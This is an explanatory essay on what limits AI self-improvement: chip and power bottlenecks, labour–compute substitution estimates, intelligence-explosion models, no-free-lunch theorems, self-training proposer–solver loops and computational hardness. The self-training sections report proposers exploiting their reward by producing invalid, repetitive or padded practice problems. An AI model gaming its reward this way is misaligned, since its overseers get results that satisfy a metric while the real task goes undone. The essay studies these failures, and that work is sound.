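An AI developer first has to use revenue or investment to order chips. An existing factory needs a few months to make advanced chips, and a new factory takes years to build. The chips then need a building and electricity. In *Energy and AI* (April 2025), the International Energy Agency estimated that a data centre can be running within two to three years, but that new transmission lines take four to eight years in advanced economies. Once the chips are running, a small experiment may take hours, while a training run for a leading model can take three months or more.

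*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) assumes that orders join a backlog and that suppliers deliver a fixed fraction of the backlog each month. If that fraction is a tenth and a laboratory doubles its orders, deliveries get halfway to their new level after about seven months and nine-tenths of the way after about 23.

In the same model, the price of a chip also rises with the number the whole industry orders. Suppose this increase is proportional to orders, and chips already cost twice what they would with almost no demand. If the industry then doubles its spending, it gets only 56% more chips. Borrowing can speed up purchases, but lenders limit it to some multiple of a company's capital. Jafari and colleagues show that capital then grows at most exponentially in the long run.

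Chan and colleagues report that the leading AI companies are already investing more, as a share of US GDP, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined.

Data centres' electricity use is growing much more slowly than training runs have. In a 2025 report, the International Energy Agency estimated that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024 and projected about 945 for 2030, an increase of roughly 15% a year. A million B200 chips, each drawing a kilowatt, need about as much power as a large nuclear reactor produces, even before cooling. For training runs to keep growing 4.5-fold a year, most of the growth would have to come from more efficient chips or from giving the largest runs a bigger share of data centres' electricity, and that share can't exceed 100%.

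Better models can earn more revenue, which pays for more compute and still better models. Whether this loop can sustain an acceleration is unknown. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models the loop, but lists the condition for self-sustaining acceleration as something researchers still have to estimate.

### How far labour can replace compute

AI research needs both cognitive labour, the thinking that people or AI systems do, and compute for experiments. If AI supplies far more labour while compute stays fixed, the effect on research depends on the **elasticity of substitution** between labour and compute. This is the percentage by which a cost-minimising firm changes the ratio of its inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. If wages rise 1% relative to the price of compute, and laboratories respond by using 2% more compute per researcher, the elasticity is 2. Economists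 call inputs substitutes if the elasticity is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

A standard formula keeps the elasticity σ constant. With equal weights on compute *K* and labour *L*, the pace of progress *Y* is

*Y* = (½*K*^ρ + ½*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

In this example, compute, labour and the pace of progress all equal 1 today, and compute stays at 1. If σ = 0.5, then ρ = −1 and the formula becomes *Y* = 2*L*/(*L* + 1). Progress never becomes more than twice as fast, however much labour is added. If σ = 2, then ρ = ½ and *Y* = ((1 + √*L*)/2)². A hundredfold increase in labour then makes progress about 30 times as fast, and the speedup has no upper limit.

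| Elasticity | Pace with 100 times the labour | Pace with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 3.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 6.0 | 32 |
| 1 | 10 | No limit |
| 2 | 30 | No limit |

The research group Epoch AI argued that a lack of compute would soon stop an acceleration driven by software alone. It based this argument on an estimate from US manufacturing, where the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital is about 0.7. AI research may be very different from manufacturing, so an estimate from AI research itself would be more useful.

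### Two estimates from the same laboratories

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) made the first such estimate. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, covering staff numbers, wages, compute and its price. They measured how much compute per employee rose when compute became cheaper relative to wages.

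Their first model gave an elasticity of 2.58. On that estimate, doubling wages relative to the price of compute leads a laboratory to use about six times as much compute per employee. At that elasticity, labour could largely replace compute.

Their other model assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest training runs, so the relevant input is research compute divided by the compute in a leading training run. This model gave an elasticity of −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that the inputs are perfect complements, so extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

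The models give different results because the price of a calculation fell while the price of a near-frontier experiment rose. Training runs grew so quickly that one large experiment became more expensive even relative to wages. Labour's share of research spending fell over the same period. In the first model, laboratories shifted their spending towards calculations as these got cheaper, which is how firms treat substitutes. In the second, they spent a growing share on experiments as these got more expensive, which suggests they couldn't do without them.

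The data can't settle which model is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments, so the data can't show laboratories choosing to run more or fewer. The first estimate is also fragile, because it fell to 0.89, just below the line between substitutes and complements, when compute prices were calculated differently.

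In a software-only acceleration, AI improves its own algorithms faster and faster on the same hardware. Whitfill and Wu show that if the elasticity is below 1, such progress can accelerate without limit only if each proportional improvement in algorithms makes the next one easier to find. They consider this implausible, since a constant number of human researchers would then be enough to cause an explosion.

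### The case that software need not wait

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a tentative note from a research organisation, argues that economists' estimates exaggerate the compute bottleneck. These estimates mostly come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, whereas AI could multiply research labour by many thousands. They also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. In a survey the note cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one.

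Forethought adds that better algorithms make experiments less compute-intensive. If training a model of a given ability takes half as much computation as before, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at that level. Near-frontier experiments may be the only ones that matter, as a sceptic could reply. The number of those that the world could run fell over the previous decade, because training runs grew faster than the total supply of AI chips, yet algorithmic progress didn't slow down. This counts against the view that staff and experiments are perfect complements, since extra staff then couldn't have made up for the missing experiments. It is weaker evidence about what would happen with fixed hardware, because much of the measured progress came from methods whose advantage grows with compute.

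The note's author also finds the implied speed limits implausibly low. The author argues that progress should be more than ten times as fast as today, and probably more than 30 times, if trillions of superintelligent researchers are designing better experiments and stopping bad ones early. That would put the elasticity between about 0.83 and 1. Even at 0.83, labour has to increase about 14,000-fold before progress reaches half its maximum speed, so the bottleneck may have little effect early on. These judgements draw on conversations with AI researchers, and nobody has tested them.

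A comment on the Alignment Forum copy of *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* questions how both sides use the formula. Equal weights imply that 1% more labour helps as much today as 1% more compute, which would be a surprising coincidence given how much faster compute has grown. The commenter imagines a world with as much compute as ours but only one slow researcher. Under the same formula, nobody could exceed that researcher's pace by more than the same small factor, though real laboratories presumably already do. With an elasticity of 0.5, lowering compute's weight from 0.5 to 0.1 would raise the maximum acceleration from twofold to tenfold.

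Forethought estimates a 10–40% chance that, despite compute bottlenecks, software improvements alone will at some point add as much within a year as a 100,000-fold increase in training compute would. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60% chance that a software-driven explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten.

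### More researchers and more capable ones

Even with enough compute for experiments, ideas get harder to find, so progress accelerates only if software improvements increase the AI workforce faster than the difficulty grows. Researchers measure this with a return, the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. A return above 1 means progress accelerates once AI does all the research. Eth and Davidson (2025) argue in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that feedback could overcome diminishing returns. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of the return from 1.2 to 1.9 across areas of AI research.

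Tadepalli (2026) objects in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that such calculations treat enough weak researchers as equal to a brilliant one. The paper's model therefore separates efficiency, the research output per unit of compute on tasks AI can already do, from capability, the share of research tasks AI can do.

Acceleration requires both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks ever faster, but progress is still limited by the tasks people have to do. If only capability improves, the chips that ran 1,000 AI researchers on half the tasks still run 1,000, now spread over more tasks.

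The estimated return is 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability. The efficiency figure compares a roughly 2.5-fold annual gain in efficiency with research staff growing about 2.4-fold a year. For capability, Tadepalli used measurements by the evaluation organisation METR of the length of tasks, in human working time, that models can complete with a 50% success rate. That length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli estimates that each doubling automates about 60% of the research work that still needs people. The estimate counts only the part of this growth that came from software, a little under half, and excludes the part that came from more compute.

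Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of simulations that varied the inputs across the range of published evidence. Tadepalli warns that 49% isn't the probability of an explosion. The model uses compute only to run AI researchers, so it doesn't cover shortages of compute for experiments or training. The simulations therefore help show whether AI can replace human researchers, but not whether human or AI researchers can replace experiments.

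### When growth would run away

Jafari and colleagues define runaway growth as capability *I* reaching infinity in a finite time. The simplest case is

d*I*/d*t* = *aI*^p

where *a* is a positive constant. Growth runs away if *p* is greater than 1, which means that doubling capability more than doubles the rate of improvement. Take a starting capability of 1 and *a* = 0.5 a year. With *p* = 1, capability grows by about 65% every year and is never infinite. With *p* = 2, it reaches 2 after one year, 4 after a year and a half, 20 after 1.9 years and infinity after two.

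Limits on power, cooling, memory and data connections cap the amount of useful processing a facility can do. Progress also depends on how much more a system achieves with the same processing as it becomes more capable. Jafari and colleagues prove that the physical caps rule out runaway growth if achievement per unit of processing rises at most roughly in proportion to capability. If it rises with the square of capability, a power cap can't prevent runaway growth in their equations, and halving the power only doubles the time it takes.

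No machine with finite memory could reach infinite capability. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) treats equations in which capability becomes infinite by some date as possible descriptions of a limited period. He shows that they also leave out the time each round of improvement takes. If every round takes at least some fixed time, only finitely many rounds fit into any finite period. Each round adds a finite amount, so capability can't become infinite on any date, even if it grows faster than exponentially.

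Ord illustrates this with a model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AI researchers develop faster computers and then run on them. If the first doubling of speed takes two years, the next takes one, then half a year, and the total time approaches four years. Suppose instead that no doubling can take less than three months. The first four doublings still take 3.75 years, but after that speed rises 16-fold a year. A chip industry that needs years to build a factory would reach its minimum doubling time much sooner.

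In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, the length of the improvement cycle also limits growth. In the paper's basic model, more compute speeds up research without changing whether improvements amplify one another. If each improvement leads to two more of the same size in the next cycle, the effect can at most double in a year with one-year cycles, but can grow 4,096-fold in a year with one-month cycles. A company that can improve its models without new chips can therefore accelerate much more than one that has to wait for a data centre.

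### A ceiling or a delay

With an elasticity below 1, a fixed stock of chips limits the pace of research but not the level of ability it can eventually reach. Progress can continue at the maximum pace as long as there are ideas left to find, though it slows if they become harder to find. The maximum pace rises in proportion to compute. At an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited labour would make research twice as fast as today, and unlimited labour with ten times the compute would make it 20 times as fast.

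For a laboratory that can keep buying chips, the compute limit is therefore mostly a delay. If the compute used in training runs keeps growing at its past rate, a tenfold increase takes about 18 months. If compute grew only as fast as the electricity projected for data centres, with no gain in chip efficiency, the same increase would take about 17 years.

Buying chips helps much less if only near-frontier experiments are informative. If training runs grow as fast as research compute, the laboratory can run no more of these experiments than before. To learn more, it would have to give research a larger share of its compute, slow the growth of its training runs, or learn to predict large-scale results from small experiments.

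## Fixed tasks and learners that set their own tasks

Extra computer chips can't improve a score that is already perfect. Checkers has about 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions, and Schaeffer (2007) reports that an effort to solve it ran from 1989 to 2007 and found that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. Othello has about 10²⁸ positions, 20 million times as many, and *Othello is Solved* (Takizawa, 2023) established by computation that perfect play also leads to a draw in that game.

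A program can still have something to learn about a solved game. *Calculating Ultra-Strong and Extended Solutions for Nine Men's Morris* (2014) calls a game weakly solved if there is a known strategy that achieves the best result from the starting position, and strongly solved if the strategy covers every position that play can reach. Checkers is weakly solved. A program that follows the known strategy never loses, so it can't improve its guaranteed result. But it could learn to win more often against fallible opponents by steering towards the many drawn positions where one small mistake loses the game.

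A system that has mastered checkers can also move on to another game. The no-free-lunch theorems seem to rule out that kind of progress too, because they concern all tasks at once.

### No free lunch, on average

David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer published the original No Free Lunch theorems in the 1990s. They showed that if all possible tasks count equally, every learner has the same average accuracy on inputs outside its training data. Wolpert explains in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) that leaving out the training inputs prevents a learner from getting credit for repeating answers it was given in training.

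The smallest useful case has three inputs, A, B and C, each labelled 0 or 1, which allows eight labellings. A learner is given the labels of A and B and has to predict the label of C. One learner always predicts that C has the same label as B, and another always predicts the opposite.

| A | B | C | "Same as B" | "Opposite of B" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Right | Wrong |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | Wrong | Right |
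| 0 | 1 | 0 | Wrong | Right |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | Right | Wrong |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Right | Wrong |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | Wrong | Right |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | Wrong | Right |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Right | Wrong |

Every learner is right four times out of eight. Once a learner has seen A and B, two labellings remain possible, and they differ on C, so any prediction is right for exactly one of them.

Learning methods share the same distribution of mistakes as well as the same average. In *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) let the learner predict the three labels in turn, seeing each one before predicting the next. Every method makes no mistakes on one of the eight sequences, one mistake on three, two mistakes on another three, and three mistakes on the last.

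Practice at learning doesn't help either, if all tasks count equally. In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) treat each task as a single item in a larger learning problem and repeat the count. After any number of earlier tasks, every possible next task is still equally common. Averaged over all tasks equally, a system gains nothing by rewriting its own learning algorithm.

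Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate the problem with a toy version of evolution. Each creature is born with a fixed rule that turns any of 19 numbers into one of the same 19, and it survives a test only if it returns the number it was given. After tests on 4, 8 and 11, every survivor handles those three correctly. But if all possible rules were equally common at the start, only one survivor in 19 will pass a test on a new number. The survivors do better if simple rules such as "repeat the input" were more common to begin with.

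### Why the equal weights matter

The same change of weights breaks the tie in the table. If 000 and 111 each have probability 1/4 and the other six labellings each have probability 1/12, the learner that predicts "same as B" is right two-thirds of the time and the contrarian is right one-third of the time.

Weighting all tasks equally is the same as deciding every label by a separate coin flip. However many flips a learner has seen, the next is still fifty-fifty, so the premise already assumes that learning is impossible. Wolpert's defence is that as many weightings favour the contrarian as favour its rival. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that this only repeats the problem, since it counts all weightings equally instead of all tasks, and that Wolpert has given no reason to do so.

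They do accept a weaker theorem. For every learner that works from data alone, there is some situation in which it does badly and another learner does well. So no learner is best everywhere, but some can still be much better than others on the tasks that actually come up.

Those tasks are very unlike the typical task in the uniform average. If each of a million inputs has one of two possible labels, fewer than one labelling in 6 × 10²⁹ has a description at least 100 bits shorter than the full list of labels. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) used trained networks to compress the labels of real datasets and found that they compressed by far more than 100 bits.

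If a classifier is right 90% of the time and states its confidence accurately, recording the correct label takes about 0.47 bits per input instead of one. A million labels then take about 470,000 bits, plus the length of the classifier. If the classifier fits into 100,000 bits, the whole description is 43% shorter than the list of labels. Random labels almost never allow such compression, and Goldblum and colleagues use that fact to prove their own no-free-lunch theorem. On a large enough set of random labels, no classifier of limited size does appreciably better than guessing.

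They also argue that neural networks prefer simple patterns. Networks designed for images could compress the labels of tables about airline delays and advertising clicks, even though these tables have no spatial structure. GPT-3 favoured number sequences generated by short formulas, and so did untrained language models with random weights. According to *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026), the common practice of keeping a network's weights small strongly favours functions with short programs, which may explain the preference for simple patterns.

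*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) objects that calling this preference "simplicity" does not justify it. Which functions have short descriptions depends on the language, so the choice of language is part of the bias. Ebtekar and colleagues agree, and propose favouring programs that are short for someone who can use all the information already available, such as existing software and datasets. They prove that another predictor can do substantially better than their ideal one only if its code contains extra information about the data. The ideal predictor isn't computable, so real predictors can only approximate it.

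A self-improving system therefore needs a suitable bias before it learns anything. Its designers and training data can supply one, and the theorems do not limit how much it can then improve on tasks with the same structure.

### Learning from an opponent that improves

In self-play, a learner plays both sides of a game and trains on the results. The idea goes back at least to Arthur Samuel's checkers program of 1959. The rules stay the same, but beating the current opponent gets harder whenever the learner improves. An equal opponent also keeps the results informative, because wins and losses stay about equally likely.

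An improving opponent does not guarantee lasting progress. A player of rock, paper, scissors who always learns to beat the latest version of itself moves from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) notes that training against a mixture of opponents, including older versions, helps reduce such cycles. Even successful self-play can't take a learner beyond perfect play, and it gives practice only at that game.

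### A model that writes its own exercises

Proposer–solver training replaces the opponent with a proposer, which writes tasks for the solver to attempt. Both roles learn from the outcome. Researchers first used this method in 2017 and 2018 to set goals for agents in navigation and control. In 2025, *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues) applied it to language models without any outside collection of problems.

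In their system, a single model takes both roles. It writes a short Python program and an input, and the computer runs the program to get the output. The solver then sees part of this triple and has to supply the rest:

- the output, given the program and the input;
- an input that would produce a given output;
- a program, given some examples of inputs and outputs and a short description.

Python checks the answer in each case. The proposer's reward depends on *s*, the share of the solver's attempts that succeed:

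reward = 0 if *s* = 0 or *s* = 1, and 1 − *s* otherwise

Suppose the solver attempts each task eight times. The proposer receives a reward of 0.75 for a task solved twice and 0.25 for one solved six times. It receives no reward for a task the solver always or never solves, because the solver would learn little or nothing from it.

Zhao and colleagues describe the formula as favouring moderate difficulty, but it gives the highest reward, 0.875, to a task the solver gets right once in eight attempts. Chance variation in the number of successes makes this preference for hard tasks less extreme. If the solver's true chance of success is *p*, the average reward over many sets of eight attempts is (1 − *p*) − (1 − *p*)⁸, where the subtracted term removes the full point that the formula 1 − *s* would otherwise give when all eight attempts fail. The average peaks at 0.65, for tasks the solver can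 do about 26% of the time. With 64 attempts per task, the peak moves to about 6%, so testing the solver more thoroughly also makes the proposer look for harder problems.

Training began with a single program that returned its input unchanged. A 7-billion-parameter coding model's average score on standard coding and mathematics tests then rose from 40.2 to 50.4. The best comparable model trained on human-selected problems, which started from a slightly different version of the same base model, scored 48.6.

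Most of the gain was in mathematics, where the average rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although all the practice tasks were about code. Larger coding models gained more: the model with 3 billion parameters gained 5.7 points, and the one with 14 billion gained 13.2. "Zero data" refers only to this stage of training, because the base model had already learned from a huge amount of human writing.

### When the questions get worse

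R-Zero, the method that Wang and colleagues ran for 15 rounds, has only the solver's majority vote to check its answers. It rewards the proposer for questions on which about half the answers agree. If *a* is the share that agree, the reward before any penalty for repetition is

1 − 2|*a* − ½|

The formula gives 1 when four of eight answers match, 0.5 when six match, and 0 when all eight match. But answers can also disagree because a question leaves out a condition or contradicts itself, and the formula doesn't distinguish such a question from a hard one.

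*Questioning the Questions* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used a stronger model, GPT-5.6-Sol, to inspect 200 of R-Zero's questions from each round. The share of valid questions fell from 76.5% in round one to 39.5% in round five. R-Zero then discards questions with very high or very low agreement. This filtering lowered the valid share in round five further, to 27.6% of the questions kept.

To find out whether the invalid questions did any harm, they trained one model on 1,273 questions, 507 of them invalid, and another on the same set with those 507 repaired. The average score on seven mathematics tests was 46.5 with the original questions and 49.9 with the repaired ones.

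The questions also became repetitive. Three types of question made up 59.5% of a sample from the fifth round. R-Zero penalises repetition, but it groups questions only by shared wording, so it split the largest type into 22 groups. If one type fills 30% of a batch and is treated as a single group, each question of that type gets a penalty of 0.30. Splitting the type evenly into 22 groups reduces the penalty to about 0.014, which is too small to have much effect on the proposer.

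Other work on such loops supports the same conclusion. *R-Diverse* (2026) reports that R-Zero typically stalls or declines after three rounds and that varied wording can hide practice of the same skills. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* found that proposers stagnate early and that standard measures of word variety don't detect this. According to *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems* (2026), this narrowing is the main way such training fails.

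Wang and colleagues found a better warning sign by training a small model on each round's text and measuring how much harder the next round's text was for it to predict. In their R-Zero run, this difference reached zero at round 3, one round before accuracy peaked, while the usual measures of variety fluctuated without a clear signal.

### Two attempted repairs

Li, Huang and colleagues built a successor to R-Zero called R-Quest. Before the loop starts, the solver learns to reject invalid questions, using examples that GPT-5.6-Sol labelled. During the loop, the proposer loses reward if more than half of the solver's responses reject a question. A frozen copy of the base model also compares each question with eight others from the same batch and blocks it if any is essentially the same exercise.

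If a fraction *q* of the batch is the same type as a question, the question passes this comparison with probability of about (1 − *q*)⁸, which is 43% when *q* is 0.1 and 6% when *q* is 0.3. Doubling the number of comparisons to 16 made the questions more varied but the solver worse, perhaps because it blocked harder versions of familiar exercises.

After ten rounds, R-Quest scored 51.9 on the mathematics tests, compared with 46.2 for the base model and 34.6 for R-Zero. On valid questions, R-Quest's most frequent answer was right 55% of the time, and R-Zero's only 2%. Removing the validity check made R-Quest collapse in the later rounds too, while removing the repetition check caused only a mild decline. The loop didn't use a stronger model while running, but it depended throughout on what it had learned from one beforehand, and those labelled examples made up a tenth of the solver's training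 data in each round.

A proposer can exploit its reward even when a perfect verifier checks every answer. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses 3,323 mathematical statements written for the proof checker Lean. For each statement still unsolved, the proposer writes an easier, related one for the solver to practise on. A third copy of the model, the Guide, scores the practice problem for relevance and clarity. The proposer's reward is this score multiplied by a score based on difficulty.

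They then removed parts of the system to see what each contributed:

- Without the Guide, over 80% of the practice problems ended in a chain of alternatives ("this or that or …"), compared with under 10% of the target statements. The conclusions grew to nearly ten times the usual length. Such problems were hard enough to earn a reward but taught the solver less.
- Without the target problems or the Guide, the proposer still produced many difficult problems that the solver learned to solve. The solver proved no more of the targets than with ordinary reinforcement learning.
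- With a proposer that never learned, the solver soon mastered everything it could offer and ran out of useful practice.

The links to the target problems mattered more than the Guide. Bailey and colleagues extrapolate the learning curves and estimate that the full system would eventually solve 67.1% of the targets, compared with 65.5% for the version without the Guide.

The full system also proved almost 10% of the 1,346 targets that ordinary reinforcement learning never solved. With 7 billion parameters, it eventually proved more of the targets than a related model with 671 billion parameters did in four attempts per target. That comparison favours the smaller model because it had trained on those same targets for about 200 rounds.

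The solver can also leave the proposer without reward. With one common training method, the solver began giving nearly the same response on every attempt, so it solved each problem either always or never. The proposer earns no reward in either case, so it stopped learning.

In fields without a reliable way to check answers, even the difficulty of a task is hard to define. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) predicts that a proposer in such fields will swing between trivial and impossible tasks, and will favor tidy, familiar tasks over ones that, for example, depend on a subtle metaphor.

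### Inventing worlds and goals

Some systems generate a learner's environment as well as its problems. POET, which researchers at Uber built in 2019, creates obstacle courses for a simulated two-legged walker. It makes new courses by randomly changing existing ones, discards those that are too easy or too hard for its current walkers, and gives priority to those least like the courses it already has. It can also move a walker to a course on which another walker trained. Some walkers moved this way learned to complete courses that walkers trained on them from the start could not.

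Another approach, PAIRED (2020), rewards the designer of an environment, such as a maze, for the gap between two learners' scores. The designer gets no reward for an impossible maze, which both learners fail, or for a trivial one, which both solve. It gets a reward only for a maze that one learner can solve and the other can't yet, and the first learner's success shows that a solution exists.

A task can be unfamiliar or difficult without being worth learning. A screen of random static is always new, but watching it teaches nothing. Edward Hughes and colleagues at Google DeepMind therefore proposed in 2024 that an open-ended system must produce things that are both novel and learnable for an observer. They are novel if an observer who stops updating its predictions keeps getting later ones wrong, and learnable if studying more of the earlier ones makes later ones easier to predict, which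 is not true of static.

A system can meet both requirements and still set tedious tasks, such as endless learnable variations on "put the red block to the left of the blue one". OMNI (2023) uses a language model to pick out the learnable tasks that people would find interesting, on the grounds that the model has learned human judgements from its training text. This method relies on a human standard from the start, and the model's judgements can be wrong for tasks unlike any that people have described.

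For language games, Schaul suggests a "meta-critic" that decides which games are worth playing. It could judge a game after the agent has played it for a while, which should be easier than predicting its value. It would still need some evidence of what the outside observer wants, such as a sample of the tasks the observer will use to test the agent.

### What stays fixed, and what practice misses

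In all these systems the learner changes some of its tasks, while other parts of the arrangement remain as the designers left them.

| System | What the system varies | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play at a board game | The opponent's skill | The rules and the definition of winning |
| Absolute Zero | Programs and inputs | Python, the three kinds of task, the restriction to programs that always give the same output |
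| R-Zero | Mathematics questions | The majority-vote rule for answers, the preferred level of agreement |
| R-Quest | Mathematics questions | The labelled examples of valid and invalid questions, the judge of repetition |
| Bailey and colleagues' system | Practice theorems | Lean, the 3,323 target statements, the Guide |
| POET | Obstacle courses | The simulated physics, the kinds of obstacle, the tests for admitting a course |

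Some of these could change too. Bailey and colleagues expect that the hardest problems will require a Guide that learns which exercises help, for example from records of which practice problems came shortly before a solution. The Guide would then learn from the target problems, which people chose.

An endless supply of new tasks can still leave out the ones an observer cares about. Suppose the observer weights four skills equally, and the solver starts at 40% on each. If the proposer's tasks all exercise one skill, the solver may reach 100% on that skill while the observer's score rises only to 55%. The gap won't show up in the system's own figures, because a proposer that targets a certain difficulty keeps the solver's success rate near that level, whichever skills the tasks exercise.

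Practice can transfer to other skills, as it did from code to mathematics in *Absolute Zero*. R-Quest's mathematical training raised its average score on coding tests by 3.9 points. But transfer can fail even within a single field, as it did for the practice theorems that had no links to the targets, despite perfect checking and plenty of solvable problems.

Tying the exercises to a list of target problems reduces that risk for those problems. It also makes the tasks fixed again, so improvement stops once the system has solved them all, unless somebody keeps adding problems. A laboratory can add problems whenever its users bring it something new, and each addition is a signal from outside the model.

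## Worst-case hardness and the problems met in practice

Some tasks may stay out of reach however much a system practises, because every program that could do them would take too long. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Lance Fortnow imagines an employee at Meta who has to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. A proposed group is easy to check because it contains only 44,850 pairs, but no known method of finding one is much faster than trying every group, and there are far too many to try.

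NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. A problem is **NP-hard** if a polynomial-time program for it would give one for every problem in NP. Researchers prove that a problem is NP-hard by reduction, which quickly translates any instance of a known NP-hard problem into an instance of the new one. Tens of thousands of problems are equivalent in this way, so either all of them have fast programs or none does. Fortnow, like most complexity theorists, believes that none does. This conjecture, P ≠ NP, remains unproved.

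If P ≠ NP, no program solves every instance of an NP-hard problem exactly in polynomial time. This doesn't determine how many instances are hard or how close a fast program can get to the best answer. It also implies nothing about instances of any fixed size, because there are finitely many of them and a program could in principle look up the answers in a table. Fortnow points out that P ≠ NP is compatible with software that works well on the problems people care about.

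### The travelling salesman

A travelling salesman wants the shortest tour that visits every city on a list and returns to the start. For 20 cities there are about 6 × 10¹⁶ possible tours. A classic method avoids listing them all by storing the shortest route through each set of cities for each city where the route could end. It starts with small sets and uses those results for larger ones. For *n* cities this takes about *n*²2ⁿ steps, or 420 million for 20 cities. A machine taking a billion billion steps a second would need just over an hour for 60 cities and about 400 million years for 100.

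*The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) still gives roughly 2ⁿ as the best guaranteed running time for the travelling salesman problem with n cities. Each extra city roughly doubles the work, so a computer a thousand times as fast can handle only about ten more cities.

According to Gwern's *Complexity no Bar to AI*, people have found the exact shortest tour of 85,900 cities, although the classic method would need a number of steps with nearly 26,000 digits. For a list of 1,904,711 cities around the world, researchers had by 2007 found a tour at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest.

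Such solvers search for a short tour while also calculating a lower limit on the length of any tour. To find a short tour, they start with a reasonable one and repeatedly swap a few of its links for shorter ones. To find the limit, they solve an easier version of the problem that also permits incomplete tours, because the best solution to that version can't be longer than the true shortest tour. If the tour's length equals the limit, the tour is optimal. Otherwise, the gap is the most by which the tour could still be shortened. Some lists of cities would defeat this approach, but it works on many that people need to solve in practice.

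Neural network training shows a similar contrast. Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved in 1988 that training a network with only three units to fit arbitrary data perfectly is NP-hard. Laboratories still train networks with billions of units, because their data are not arbitrary and the fit doesn't have to be perfect.

Settling for approximate answers doesn't always remove the hardness. The Max Cut problem is to divide the members of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. A fast algorithm from the 1990s guarantees about 87.8% of the maximum. In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Mathocalypse* that this result makes it NP-hard to guarantee even slightly better approximations for many problems of this kind. But such a guarantee has to hold for every network, including the worst case,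 so a program may still do much better on most networks.

### A theorem about learning to behave like people

*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) makes the most ambitious argument of this kind about AI. It claims to prove that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is computationally intractable, and concludes that any AI built in the short run is "at best" a decoy.

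In their formal problem, a learner draws examples from a distribution *D*, which pairs situations with things people might do in them. It also receives a limit on program length. In polynomial time, it must find a program *A* within that limit such that

Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| + ε(*n*)

Here *s* is a new situation described in *n* bits, *B* is the set of possible behaviours, and *B*ₛ is the set of human-like ones in that situation. The fraction is the probability that a randomly chosen behaviour is human-like. The margin ε(*n*) may shrink as *n* grows, but no faster than one over a fixed power of *n*. If 10 of 1,000 behaviours are human-like, the program only has to beat 1% by a small margin. The other conditions also favour the learner, since the examples contain no errors and it may use any method.

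The reduction uses a decision problem in which it is guaranteed that either some program within the length limit is always right about *D*, or no such program does appreciably better than chance. The task is to determine which. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that a fast randomised program for this kind of problem would give fast randomised programs for everything in NP. A fast learner would provide such a program, because one could run the learner and test on fresh examples whether the program it returns beats chance. So if some problem in NP has no fast randomised program, which is a slightly stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, the fast learner can't exist.

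*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) finds the flaw in the proof's treatment of the distribution *D*. The informal argument concerns human behaviour, but the proof lets *D* be any distribution that a program can sample in polynomial time. It therefore establishes that no method can learn all such distributions. One of them might describe imaginary people who encrypt every reply with a secret key, and a learner that failed on those people could still learn to hold an ordinary conversation. Similarly, the hardness of the travelling salesman problem doesn't show that a tour of Germany is hard to plan.

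Guerzhoy sees fundamental barriers to repairing the proof. A new version would need a definition of "human-like" precise enough to prove that this particular behaviour is hard to learn. It would also have to account for the learner's biases, which the no-free-lunch theorems likewise cancel out by averaging over all tasks. Restricting the claim to some especially hard part of human behaviour would require defining that part.

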